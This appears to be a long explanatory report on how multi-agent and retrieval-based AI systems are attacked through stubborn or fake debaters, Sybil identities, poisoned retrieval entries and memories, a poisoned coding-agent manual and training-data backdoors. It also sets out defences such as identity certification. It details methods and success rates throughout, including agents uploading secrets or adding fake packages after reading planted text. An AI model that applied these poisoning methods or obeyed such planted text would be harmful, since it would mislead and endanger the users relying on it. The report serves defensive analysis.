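The fake debaters may not account for all of the lost accuracy either. The agent that Cui and Du compromised ran DeepSeek-R1, the stronger of the two models in the group. A group made up only of the weaker model did far worse than the mixed group even with no attacker, so some of the drop may come from losing the best problem-solver. In a fairer test, where every agent ran Qwen1.5-32B, the same attack lowered accuracy from 94% to 78%. Neither test includes a compromised agent that lied only under its own name, so the separate effect of the fake debaters remains unmeasured.

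Debate can also create false agreement with no attacker present. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that panels of model judges lost almost all their disagreement after a single round. Replacing any one judge's vote with a vote based on running the code did not change the majority in any of 2,037 instances. An honest agent that tests a fix after the others have agreed may therefore be too late to change the outcome. A store would gather more information by collecting each agent's report before showing that agent the other reports.

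### Can agents agree when some of them lie?

Lamport and colleagues proved the one-third limit on liars by assuming that honest participants follow a set procedure exactly, but a language model generates each message anew from a prompt.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on any whole number between 0 and 50 that one of them had started with. With no liars, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in such an agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Merely mentioning in the prompt that liars might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

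Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four liars to eight honest agents running the larger model. Even one liar sharply reduced the rate of agreement. Most failed runs timed out, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number. However, the researchers had told the liars to prevent agreement, not to get a particular number accepted, and the liars could not forge identities or tell different agents different things. An attacker who wants a bridge listed as closed is trying to get a particular claim accepted, and has more freedom in an open store.

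Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, with 15 honest agents using Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. In theory, 15 honest participants can tolerate seven liars if they follow a suitable procedure. At one setting, the agents agreed in 7 of 10 trials without liars, 1 of 10 with two liars and 3 of 10 with four. Four liars probably appear less harmful than two because the samples are so small.

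A simple program corrected the problem. Before each agent read the proposals, the program removed as many of the highest and lowest numbers as there were liars, and the agents then agreed in every trial at that setting. It still worked when it removed six numbers from each end and there were four liars or fewer. But these liars were told to push towards the extremes, which are the numbers the program removes. As with the median, a liar that stayed within the honest range would escape the filter. The agents also only had to agree with each other, since there was no correct number.

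### How one stubborn agent sways a network

When agents keep revising their views in response to each other, a single participant that never changes its mind can gain influence far beyond its one vote. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, explain this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists devised to describe how opinions change in groups of people. In each round, an agent's new belief is

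*γ* × initial belief + (1 − *γ*) × [*α* × current belief + (1 − *α*) × average belief of its peers]

Here *γ* measures how firmly the agent holds to its initial belief, and *α* measures how slowly it moves from its current one. The average can weight some peers more than others. After enough rounds the beliefs stop changing, and each agent's final belief is a mixture of its initial belief and its peers' final beliefs. The share that comes from its peers is called *ψ*.

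Suppose five honest agents start out certain that Mill Bridge is open, while an attacker keeps insisting that it is closed. Everyone hears everyone else, so the attacker is one of the five voices that each honest agent listens to, giving it a weight *w* of 0.2. Let *ψ* be 0.8, and let *b* be the probability that an honest agent finally gives to "closed". By symmetry, all five honest agents end up with the same *b*, so

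*b* = *ψ* × [*w* + (1 − *w*) × *b*]

and therefore

*b* = *ψw* / (1 − *ψ*(1 − *w*)) = 0.16 / 0.36 ≈ 0.44

If the honest agents listened only to the attacker's direct messages and not to each other's changing views, *b* would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The rest of *b* comes from feedback, as honest agents that have moved towards "closed" influence the others. If the attacker runs three identities instead of one, they make up three of the seven identities that each honest agent hears, and *b* rises to 0.63. If *ψ* is 1, honest agents give no weight to what they first saw, and *b* becomes 1 however little weight the attacker has.

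The attacker's position in the network also matters. In a star network, where all messages pass through a central agent, an attacker at the centre brings *b* to 0.8. An attacker at the edge can reach the other agents only through an honest centre, and the honest agents' average *b* is about 0.28.

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on six models, using 100 questions about common sense and 100 about choosing software tools. They told the attacker to defend a wrong answer for ten rounds. In groups of six, the attacker turned 65% of initially correct answers wrong when it was at the centre of a star network, 33% when everyone was connected, and 24% when it was at the edge of the star. The theory predicts this order. When the researchers fitted the equation to the rounds up to the seventh, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three, depending on the model and the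 questions.

The attacker needs no special access to do this. As Abedini explains in idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), it only argues persistently through the normal channels, without taking control of the other agents or changing their instructions.

Adding honest agents to a fully connected network reduces an attacker's influence, which shrinks towards zero as the network grows if every agent gets equal attention. An attacker at the centre of a star network keeps its influence over every agent, however many there are. If a shared store shows every agent the same top-ranked entry, whoever controls that entry may have similar influence.

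As one defence, Abedini and colleagues scored each agent on ten warm-up questions and showed the scores to the other agents. This cut the attacker's success rate against GPT-5 mini from 19% to 2%. But when the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and only then began to lie, its success rate rose to 83%, far higher than with no scores. Rechecking agents on a random fifth of the later questions reduced it to 35%.

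### Do newer models resist better?

More capable models seem harder to sway on questions they can work out for themselves. Cui and Du noticed that models trained to reason at length trusted their own first answers more than older models did. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, asking models to reason first cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. Size alone does not reliably predict conformity. A 2025 study by Weng and colleagues found that larger models were more independent, but Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between conformity and the number of parameters a model uses at once. Conformity on MMLU ranged from 1.8% in their most resistant model to 83.7% in the least resistant.

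Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, confirmed that even frontier models conform to a manufactured consensus. They asked the models the same question many times, with and without the consensus, and compared the spread of answers. This let them detect a shift even where a model's most common answer stayed the same.

Resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. In a later article, Microsoft Research reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injections that fooled smaller models such as GPT-4o in a simulated marketplace. But on the live platform, even GPT-5 agents struggled with malicious messages passed on by their peers. The tests used different models, attacks and settings, so comparing them can't separate the effect of a better model from that of an easier test. The newest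 GPT models on that platform have also since been superseded.

To measure progress, researchers would need to give successive models the same false report from one, three and ten witnesses, along with an equal number of true reports. The true reports are needed because a model that rejected both kinds would be no safer to rely on than one that accepted both. Better reasoning cannot catch every attack, because three honest vans and three Sybil identities can send exactly the same words about Mill Bridge, and a model that sees only those words cannot tell them apart.

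## Can a few poisoned entries mislead every agent that reads them?

A few poisoned entries can mislead most of the agents that read them, and sometimes one is enough. An agent searches the store and reads only the handful of entries that best match its question, so an attacker who gets a false entry into that handful doesn't have to outnumber the honest reports.

### How a search chooses what an agent reads

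A typical search works in four steps.

1. A small model turns the question into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar lists.
2. The search compares the question's embedding with the embedding of every entry and gives each entry a similarity score.
3. It copies the highest-scoring entries, often between three and ten, into the agent's input.
4. The agent's language model reads them and answers.

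Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the question "Is Mill Bridge open?" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an entry has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). A common similarity score multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

| Entry | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Is Mill Bridge open? No, it is shut until Friday. (false) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |
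| Mill Bridge and Weir Road passable, light traffic. | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.80 |
| Crossed Mill Bridge 09:10, road dry, on schedule. | (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | 0.77 |
| Ferry Bridge open again after repairs. | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Mill Bridge toll receipt, van 12. | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 |

The false entry ranks first because its wording resembles the question, whereas the honest agents recorded what they saw. An agent that reads the top three entries gets one false report and two true ones. The false entry would stay first even if honest agents added another thousand entries scoring 0.80 or less. If the attacker adds two more entries that score above 0.80, the agent reads only false reports. The attacker therefore needs three entries here, compared with about 600 fakes in a majority vote against a thousand honest agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI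 Agents* (2026) points out that retrieval systems select entries for relevance, not trustworthiness.

### PoisonedRAG and its successors

Researchers call this way of answering retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) picked 100 questions, chose a wrong answer for each, and planted five false passages per question in a database of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. A system running Google's PaLM 2 then gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time.

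A planted passage has to rank near the top of the search results and then lead the model to the wrong answer. Passages that only repeated the question always came up in the search but produced the wrong answer just 3% of the time. False passages that weren't written to match the question's wording produced it 69% of the time.

The models in that test are long out of date, and the set-up favoured the attacker. The system read five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so almost everything the model read was false. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that the method works only when false passages outnumber correct ones in the search results. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and found them much less effective on expanded versions of the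 standard question sets. According to *Confundo* (2026), earlier attacks also depended on the system leaving documents unprocessed, as it may do with short ones.

Newer attacks use only one passage. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) planted one false passage for each of 921 questions and tested four systems, all running GPT-5-mini. One version stated only the wrong answer. The engineered version added that many outdated sources give a different answer and that the latest data confirm this one. The table shows how often each system adopted the wrong answer once its search had found the passage, counting only questions it got right without an attack.

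| How the system reads | Plain passage | Engineered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Reads ten passages once | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Ten agents read one passage each, then debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| One agent searches as often as it likes | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Program sifts about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The engineered passage came up in nearly every search. The plain one came up in only about 61% of searches, except in the system that sifted thousands of passages. But for three of the four systems, the persuasive wording added more to the attacker's success than the better ranking did. That wording would work particularly well in a store of road reports, because earlier reports about a road are often out of date.

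An agent that can search again may find sources that contradict the lie, which probably explains part of its resistance. The system that sifted 2,600 passages did best against the engineered passage, but Korn couldn't tell how much of this was due to the system's method and how much to having so many honest passages to read. The debating system is hard to judge because it gave no definite answer to 41% of the questions even without an attack.

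An attack's success also depends on the model. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), an attack that combined two documents succeeded 46.7% of the time against GPT-5.3, 60.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% against Llama 4. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight models and found that none was the most effective against every model.

Reading more entries doesn't help if the attacker has planted several. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) divided a false claim among five documents. Each was mostly innocent text with a short slanted passage, such as one that took the false claim for granted. Across 108 configurations, reading five documents instead of two raised the attack's success rate by about 8 percentage points on average. Adding a clean second database lowered it by about 8 points, but poisoning that database too raised it by 11.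 Most of the text looked normal when scored sentence by sentence, so a reviewer who inspects one document at a time would probably miss the attack.

### Poison that stays in memory

Many agents keep notes from past tasks in a memory that they search before starting a new task. A team of agents may share one memory. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes how a note can then pass between agents that never exchange a message. One agent writes the note, the memory system moves it to the shared store, and another agent retrieves it later.

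Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested what a traitor can do with such a memory. Three agents running GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, answered multiple-choice questions together and saved the full record of every question they got right. On an early question, the traitor gave the correct answer but attached a false correction about a later question. The team got the early question right, so the memory saved the false correction with the rest of the record. When the later question came up, the search retrieved the false correction.

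| Type of question | Traitor makes the claim in discussion | False note in memory, traitor absent | False note in memory, traitor points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| Medical | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| Common misconceptions | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |

The percentages are the share of questions on which the team switched from the right answer to the attacker's. The other agents usually rejected the claim when it came from one teammate, but often accepted it when it came from the team's own records. In one medical case, an agent recognised the right answer, that a drug was a problem for patients with heart disease, but still followed the note.

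The false note gained credibility from an unrelated success. Confirmations in a shared store can have the same effect, because agents that confirm a working fix also appear to endorse any false remark its author added below it.

A more selective memory system reduced the attack's success rate to between 22% and 40%. An agent that audited the records afterwards helped more with reasoning questions, where a false claim conflicts with the reasoning steps, than with medical questions, where the attack's success rate fell only from 79.1% to 67.2%. However, the traitor had an unusual advantage because it knew the questions in advance.

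Outsiders can also poison a memory by planting text in something the agent reads. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that presents an instruction to forward invoices as the user's own preference. An agent that stores this "preference" may keep forwarding invoices long after the email has left its input. The researchers tested agents running GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. They added one malicious text of this kind to an agent's first task, then let the agent continue as normal. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. When an optimiser adapted the text to each system, the range rose to 30.1% to 71.0%.

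Four of the memory systems stored the initial poisoned text almost every time. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts facts from each session instead of keeping the whole record, stored it in only 61% of runs. An agent that acted on the text might also record its action as a new memory, which would remain after the original was deleted.

Honest memories dilute the poison somewhat. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 earlier conversations, the agents acted on the poison in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with one memory system they never did. But in that test, the worst-affected system still misled the agent at least once in 45% of runs.

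Deployed assistants also store false memories. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that an attack planted the attacker's chosen memory in 24 of 25 attempts against both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In simulated agent tasks, planted memories surfaced 94% to 98% of the time when the new request was closely related to the attacker's goal, but only 13% to 18% of the time when it was not.

*MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memories corrupted 55% to 67% of responses across ten undefended agents. Memories that came from other agents or from tools did more damage than those that came from users, which makes the finding especially relevant to shared stores. To reduce the risk, an operator could make agents store and look up less, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that ready storage and retrieval also make memory useful on long tasks.

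### A poisoned manual for coding agents

Coding agents already consult shared documentation. The AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced Context Hub, which serves them guides to software interfaces. Volunteers contribute the guides, and agents can leave notes on them for other agents. LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes a March 2026 test of the service by Mickey Shmueli, who develops LAP, a competitor.

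Shmueli wrote two guides to real payment and banking interfaces and included a non-existent software package in each. The guides also told the agent to add the package to the project's standing guidelines, a file that coding agents read at the start of later sessions. Shmueli served the guides from a local copy of Context Hub, so they never reached the public one, and ran the agents 80 times on each of three sizes of Anthropic's Claude.

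| Model | Added the fake package to the project | Added it to the guidelines | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku (smallest) | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Sonnet | 44% | 58% | 48% |
| Opus (largest) | 0% | 19% | 49% |

An attacker could register the missing package name and fill it with malicious code. The changed guidelines could do more lasting harm because every agent that later works on a copy of the project will read them. In some runs, Sonnet flagged the package as suspicious but still added it.

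The test's instructions told the agents to look everything up in Context Hub and follow the setup steps they found there, which may have made them more compliant. Newer Claude models have also replaced the ones tested. Still, at least one other documentation service has had a similar weakness. LAP cites ContextCrush, a flaw in Context7 that let attackers feed unfiltered text to agents. The security company Noma Security disclosed the flaw in February 2026, and Context7's operator fixed it that month.

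### Why filters catch commands but miss lies

Shmueli's guides contained a false claim, that the setup needs a certain package, and an instruction to add that package to the guidelines. Security filters are much better at finding the instruction than the false claim.

A false fact is harder to recognise than an injected instruction, which addresses the model, tells it to do something, and often claims authority or tells it to disregard earlier orders. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) gives the example of a stored note with the wrong number of Spotify playlists for a user. A filter that checks only the text can't catch this note because it is worded just like a true one.

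Tests of detectors confirm this. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports that a detector achieved an F1 score of 96.8% on overt injections. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were justified, and 100% is perfect.) But when an attacker swapped one fact for another within a document, the detector missed nearly all the changes, and adjusting its settings didn't help.

Training a filter to detect injected instructions can make it worse at detecting false claims. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 14.3% of PoisonedRAG's false passages before it was trained on injected instructions and only 0.7% afterwards. The training probably narrowed what the detector flagged from odd text in general to commands.

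A false fact can also change what an agent does, just as an instruction can. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. A false note that its owner habitually issued refunds led the agent to treat unauthorised refunds as routine. In another case, the attacker added a web address to the owner's profile as a backup location. When the owner asked for a backup, the agent uploaded passwords and keys to the attacker. A rule against following commands in documents would not have prevented this, because the agent was following its owner's request. A store needs evidence from outside the text to catch such false entries.

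### When reports become training data

False reports can also reach agents through the data used to train their models. Developers train language models on text from the public web, and may later fine-tune them (train them further) on a smaller collection, such as records of agents' work. Reports from a shared store could end up in either dataset. This route is slower, because a poisoned report has no effect until someone trains a model on it. But after that, deleting the report from the store won't remove its influence from the model.

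Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents such an attack takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

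Researchers had previously assumed an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number of poisoned documents needed is instead the same for any dataset size, a larger dataset only gives the attacker more places to hide them.

The poisoned documents implanted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the main experiment, the model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. In other experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German or, after fine-tuning, comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In the fine-tuning tests too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

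None of this shows that 250 documents could train a model to deny a well-known fact. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so even a large number of them doesn't contradict the poisoned ones. But every true document about the capital of France would contradict a false claim about it, and a larger dataset contains more of those documents. The model would also have to repeat the false claim however users phrased the question, whereas a trigger is always the same. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) studies false facts separately from trigger attacks and cites earlier tests that distinguish learning a fact from recalling it consistently.

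Obscure facts may be easier to falsify. If the training data contain only ten true documents about a minor software library, a few dozen false ones might outweigh them. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, or whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did find that continued training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

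### What Sybil identities add

As with the malicious software fix, an attacker can use extra identities to confirm a false entry and push it up the rankings, even when a store ranks entries mainly by similarity.

Suppose the store adds 0.02 to an entry's similarity score for each confirmation. The two honest reports about Mill Bridge have one confirmation each, so their scores rise to 0.82 and 0.79. The attacker posts a natural-sounding false report that scores only 0.70, but seven Sybil identities confirm it, which raises it to 0.84 and puts it first. The attacker no longer needs to copy the wording of the question, which might have revealed that the entry was planted. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for running knowledge bases shared by agents, puts the cost of each additional agent identity at close to zero.

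Extra identities also help an attacker repeat itself without getting caught. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier attack on agent memory that needed hundreds of identical copies, and notes that simple deduplication would have stopped it. But deleting exact duplicates had no effect on the attack by Zou and colleagues, because each of their passages was worded differently. A store could limit how many entries an account may post on one topic, but an attacker with five identities could still post five paraphrases, one from each.

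Repeating a claim can persuade a model even when the source is poor. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeated claims disrupted models' usual preference for more credible sources. Instructions to consider credibility weakened the effect but did not remove it. However, the evidence is mixed. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which paraphrases of a single argument outweighed several distinct arguments, and another in which paraphrases did little to improve models' answers while varied documents helped a lot.

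False endorsements already make up most of the feedback in at least one real system. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries in which AI agents receive feedback from those who have dealt with them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined such registries on three blockchains and flagged 92.6% of the feedback on one of them, Base, as coming from Sybil identities. Feedback with a claimed proof of payment was flagged at the same rate and was no more reliable, because the registry did not check that the payment had been made.

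## Can a network make sure that each participant counts only once?

A network can do this only if a trusted party checks who is joining. Without that check, the network has only names and messages to go on, and Douceur proved in 2002 that these can't reliably distinguish ten participants from one participant with ten names. Checking newcomers can make false identities much harder to get, but people can still rent out a genuine identity or lose control of it.

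### Entities and identities

Douceur distinguishes entities from identities. An entity is an actual participant, such as a computer, and an identity is a name it presents to others. Each honest entity presents one identity, while a faulty entity may present as many as others will accept.

Conditions in this model are better than on any real network. Every message reaches every honest entity within a fixed time, nobody can jam the network, and nobody has enough computing power to break the cryptography. An entity can use the fingerprint of a cryptographic key as its identity, and nobody else can forge it. If Sybil attacks work even under these conditions, faster connections and stronger cryptography won't stop them.

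The model leaves out direct cables between entities. A cable would show that a separate machine is at the other end, so whoever laid the cables would in effect be a central authority.

Without an authority, an entity can test each newcomer itself (direct validation) or accept newcomers that existing members vouch for (indirect validation). Douceur gives four short proofs showing how these approaches fail.

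### Testing newcomers

Direct validation sets a task that several machines could do together but one machine could not do alone. Douceur describes three versions.

- Communication: the tester broadcasts a request and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short time. A single connection can send only so many.
- Storage: the tester sends each identity a large amount of unique data that it can't compress, then asks for excerpts. The tester needs to keep only a few small samples to check the answers.
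- Computation: the tester picks a random number *y*. The identity must find an *x* and a *z* such that a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns *x*, *y* and *z* together into a number ending in *n* binary zeros. The only way to do this is trial and error. If *n* is 20, it takes about a million tries on average, but the tester can check the answer in one.

These tests measure resources, so they count participants correctly only if all participants have similar resources. The tests have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. If that participant is an agent on a phone and the attacker has a server 100 times as fast, the server can pass the computation test as 100 phones. In general, an attacker with *ρ* times the minimum resources can present *ρ* identities, rounded down. Making the test harder doesn't help, because the phone will fail before the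 server does.

The tester must also test every identity at the same time. Suppose a shared store sets the puzzle only when a new agent registers. The server can pass as 100 phones this minute and another 100 the next, because its computing power is free again once it has solved the first batch of puzzles. It can collect an unlimited number of identities this way. To prevent this, the store would have to retest all its existing members whenever it admitted new ones.

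Storage is a partial exception. A tester can keep asking for new excerpts, and an identity that deleted its data to make room for the next test will eventually fail. But for the test to work, the data must fill most of a participant's storage, which leaves little space for anything else. Douceur suggests using data that is worth storing anyway, encrypted differently for each participant.

### Letting members vouch for newcomers

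Testing everyone is a lot of work, so a network might admit any newcomer that *q* existing members vouch for. This fails completely once attackers hold *q* accepted identities, because those identities can vouch for any number of others.

Attackers can reach that number if they have *q* entities among them, or if they have fewer entities but enough resources to pass the direct tests *q* times. Douceur shows that *f* attackers can always pass the tests *q* times if their combined resources equal those of *q* + *f* minimal participants. (The extra *f* is there because each attacker may have some resources left over, but not enough to pass as another participant.) If a store requires ten vouchers, one attacker with the resources of eleven phones can always get past it.

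Even an attacker with a single phone can succeed if members run their tests at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest members and *q* is ten. The attacker divides the members into 100 groups of ten and presents a different name to each group, one group after another. The phone passes each test fairly, so ten honest members can vouch for each name without lying, and the attacker ends up with 100 identities.

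This makes a network much more fragile. A network that can tolerate faults in just under a third of its identities, as in the Byzantine generals problem, can tolerate only about one faulty entity in 300 if each faulty entity can present 100 identities.

Members could try to run all their tests at once. Douceur shows that an honest participant can merge computational puzzles from many testers and solve them as one, and that a simple check exposes an attacker who reuses one merged solution for two identities. Storage tests probably can't be combined this way, because space filled with one tester's data can't also hold another's.

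A network without an authority would therefore need participants with nearly equal resources. It would also have to test them all at the same time and accept an identity only if more participants vouch for it than there are faulty participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. A small fleet of identical delivery robots might meet them, but its owner could count the robots directly without using these tests.

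### Free registration on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had almost no limits on registration. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found a key in the site's public code that let anyone read and change its database, which listed 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could have registered millions of agents with a simple loop. People could also post as agents, since the site had no way to check whether an AI had written a post. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

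Running many agents is a Sybil attack only if their owner passes them off as independent. Wiz thinks the average of 88 agents per owner probably reflects how new such networks are, "rather than a flaw".

The average also reveals little about how the agents were distributed. If 16,900 owners had ten agents each, the other 100 would have had about 13,000 each, and those 100 would be the ones to investigate. No one had verified that the 17,000 owner accounts belonged to different people, so the true number of agents per person may have been higher.

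Evidence of an attack would have to come from the agents' behavior, such as one owner's agents repeatedly voting for each other while appearing to be unrelated. One agent in the database had only 18 followers but 502,223 karma, Moltbook's measure of reputation. That looks odd, but Wiz draws no conclusion from it, and an outsider could have changed the scores directly while the database was open.

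### How much a false identity has to cost

If an operator can't prevent Sybil identities, it can try to make them too expensive. An attack that needs *s* identities at a price of *c* each loses money if

*s* × *c* > *G*

where *G* is what the attacker stands to gain. The table shows the price per identity that would deter an attacker who could gain $50,000 from each of the attacks in earlier sections.

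| Attack | Identities needed | Price must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Outvote 1,000 honest agents that are right 80% of the time | about 600 | $83 |
| Outvote 1,000 honest agents that are right 60% of the time | about 200 | $250 |
| Post a false software fix and confirm it | 7 | $7,143 |
| Fill the top three search results, one entry per identity | 3 | $16,667 |

A price that protects a large vote may therefore give no protection to a store that agents search. The condition also has to count everything the attacker gains before the store removes the fake identities. If the same 600 identities can swing ten votes worth $50,000 each, the price has to be ten times as high as it would be for one vote.

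The simplest way to set a price is to charge a registration fee, but honest participants have to pay it too. In the first row of the table, a fee of $84 would cost the attacker $50,400 and the thousand honest agents $84,000. Whenever an attacker needs fewer identities than there are honest ones, a fee high enough to deter the attack costs the honest participants more in total than the attacker could have gained. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) object that fees are hardest on people with low incomes and still don't stop the most profitable kinds of abuse. Checking for a credit card without charging it has similar problems, and people can get around it with virtual cards.

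A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest participants. Suppose each identity deposits $200, and the store keeps the money if it catches that identity lying. If it catches half of all liars, the attacker with 600 fakes expects to lose 600 × 0.5 × $200 = $60,000, which is more than the $50,000 gain. An honest participant loses only the interest, or $10 a year at 5%.

However, deposits work only if the store can find out who lied. If the truth about Mill Bridge never comes out, the attacker gets all the money back. If the store punishes too quickly, it will take deposits from honest agents whose camera images were misleading. A rich attacker may also accept the loss.

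Proof of work requires participants to spend computing time instead of money on each identity, by solving a puzzle like Douceur's. It needs no payment system or personal information, but it burdens honest participants with slow machines far more than attackers with fast ones. Suppose an attacker can rent a server 100 times as fast as a phone for $1 an hour. If the puzzle takes a phone one minute, 600 identities would cost this attacker about 10 cents. Raising the cost to $20 per identity would require a puzzle that takes the server 20 hours and the phone 83 days.

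Bitcoin instead uses proof of work to give participants influence in proportion to their computing power, however many names they use. This makes extra identities useless, but it doesn't count each participant only once. In a store of road reports that worked this way, whoever had the most computing power would decide whether the bridge was listed as open.

### Certifying agents

A certifying authority checks each applicant's identity, for instance by looking at a passport, and then signs the applicant's cryptographic key. A store that trusts the authority can verify the signature and refuse any key without one. Unlike a puzzle, this can limit a rich applicant to one identity. But the checks cost money, and a careless official, a bribe or a stolen signing key can let in any number of fakes.

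Some systems implicitly depend on a central authority. Douceur gives the example of CFS, a storage network that derived each computer's identity partly from its internet address. This limited false identities only because a central body, ICANN, oversaw the allocation of addresses. A proposed privacy feature for the next version of internet addressing would have removed much of this protection without any change to CFS.

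Websites that require a phone number rely on telephone companies in much the same way. Adler and colleagues point out that virtual numbers have made this a weak check, and that email addresses and even hardware security keys aren't scarce enough to show that two users are different people.

No generally accepted authority certifies AI agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues compare the missing authority to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that certifies websites and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. They suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to set up an equivalent for agents, but none has done so. The equivalent would also need to make sure that each participant counts only once. Let's Encrypt doesn't do this, because a website certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain name, and one person can own hundreds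 of domain names.

Withdrawing a credential is also difficult. Reid and colleagues explain that nobody can reliably announce that a credential is no longer valid without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check it. Existing decentralised systems therefore make credentials expire quickly. If credentials last a day, a thief can use a stolen one for at most a day after the issuer stops renewing it, but an agent that runs all year needs 365 renewals. Reid and colleagues consider such short-lived credentials a poor fit for long-running agents.

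Some standards for identifying agents are already in use. With Web Bot Auth, an agent cryptographically signs its requests to a website, and the site checks the signature against the agent operator's published key. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes how Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use Web Bot Auth to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations adopt such identifiers even where websites don't require them.

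A valid signature shows which key an agent holds, but not how many other keys belong to the same person. Payment networks can solve this problem because a bank has already checked who the cardholder is, but a public store of road reports has no bank to do this.

The IETF's *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026) covers how to check whether an agent is legitimate and acting within its authority. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing as a standard, and was due to expire on 3 October 2026.

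### One credential per person

A personhood credential certifies that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. Adler and colleagues argue that AI makes such credentials necessary because it can increasingly imitate people online, but can't show up at an office or break modern cryptography. They cite a 2017 US consultation on internet regulation that received nearly 18 million comments from bots.

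The proposal has two basic requirements. The issuer must give each person at most one credential and take steps against theft and transfer, such as making holders re-authenticate periodically. The credential must also protect privacy, so that the issuer can't see where people use it and websites can't link their activity, even if they all share their records.

These requirements seem to conflict because a website has to recognise a returning person without learning who that person is. The following method is one way to reconcile them.

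1. At enrolment, the person's phone creates a secret number. The issuer checks that the person is eligible and signs the number without seeing it.
2. When the person joins a store, the phone combines the secret number with the store's name and scrambles the result into a pseudonym.
3. The phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the store that the pseudonym comes from a properly signed number but reveals nothing else.
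4. If the person tries to join again, the phone can only produce the same pseudonym, so the store recognises the duplicate. Another store's name gives a different pseudonym, and nobody can tell that the two belong together.

A store could allow more than one account per person, for example three unconnected accounts, and still prevent anyone from having 600. The store can also suspend a pseudonym, which prevents the person from dropping a bad record and starting again.

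Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, so that no single body controls who can take part. But if a store accepts credentials from five issuers and can't tell when two credentials belong to the same person, each person can have five accounts. An attacker who needs 600 identities then needs 120 people.

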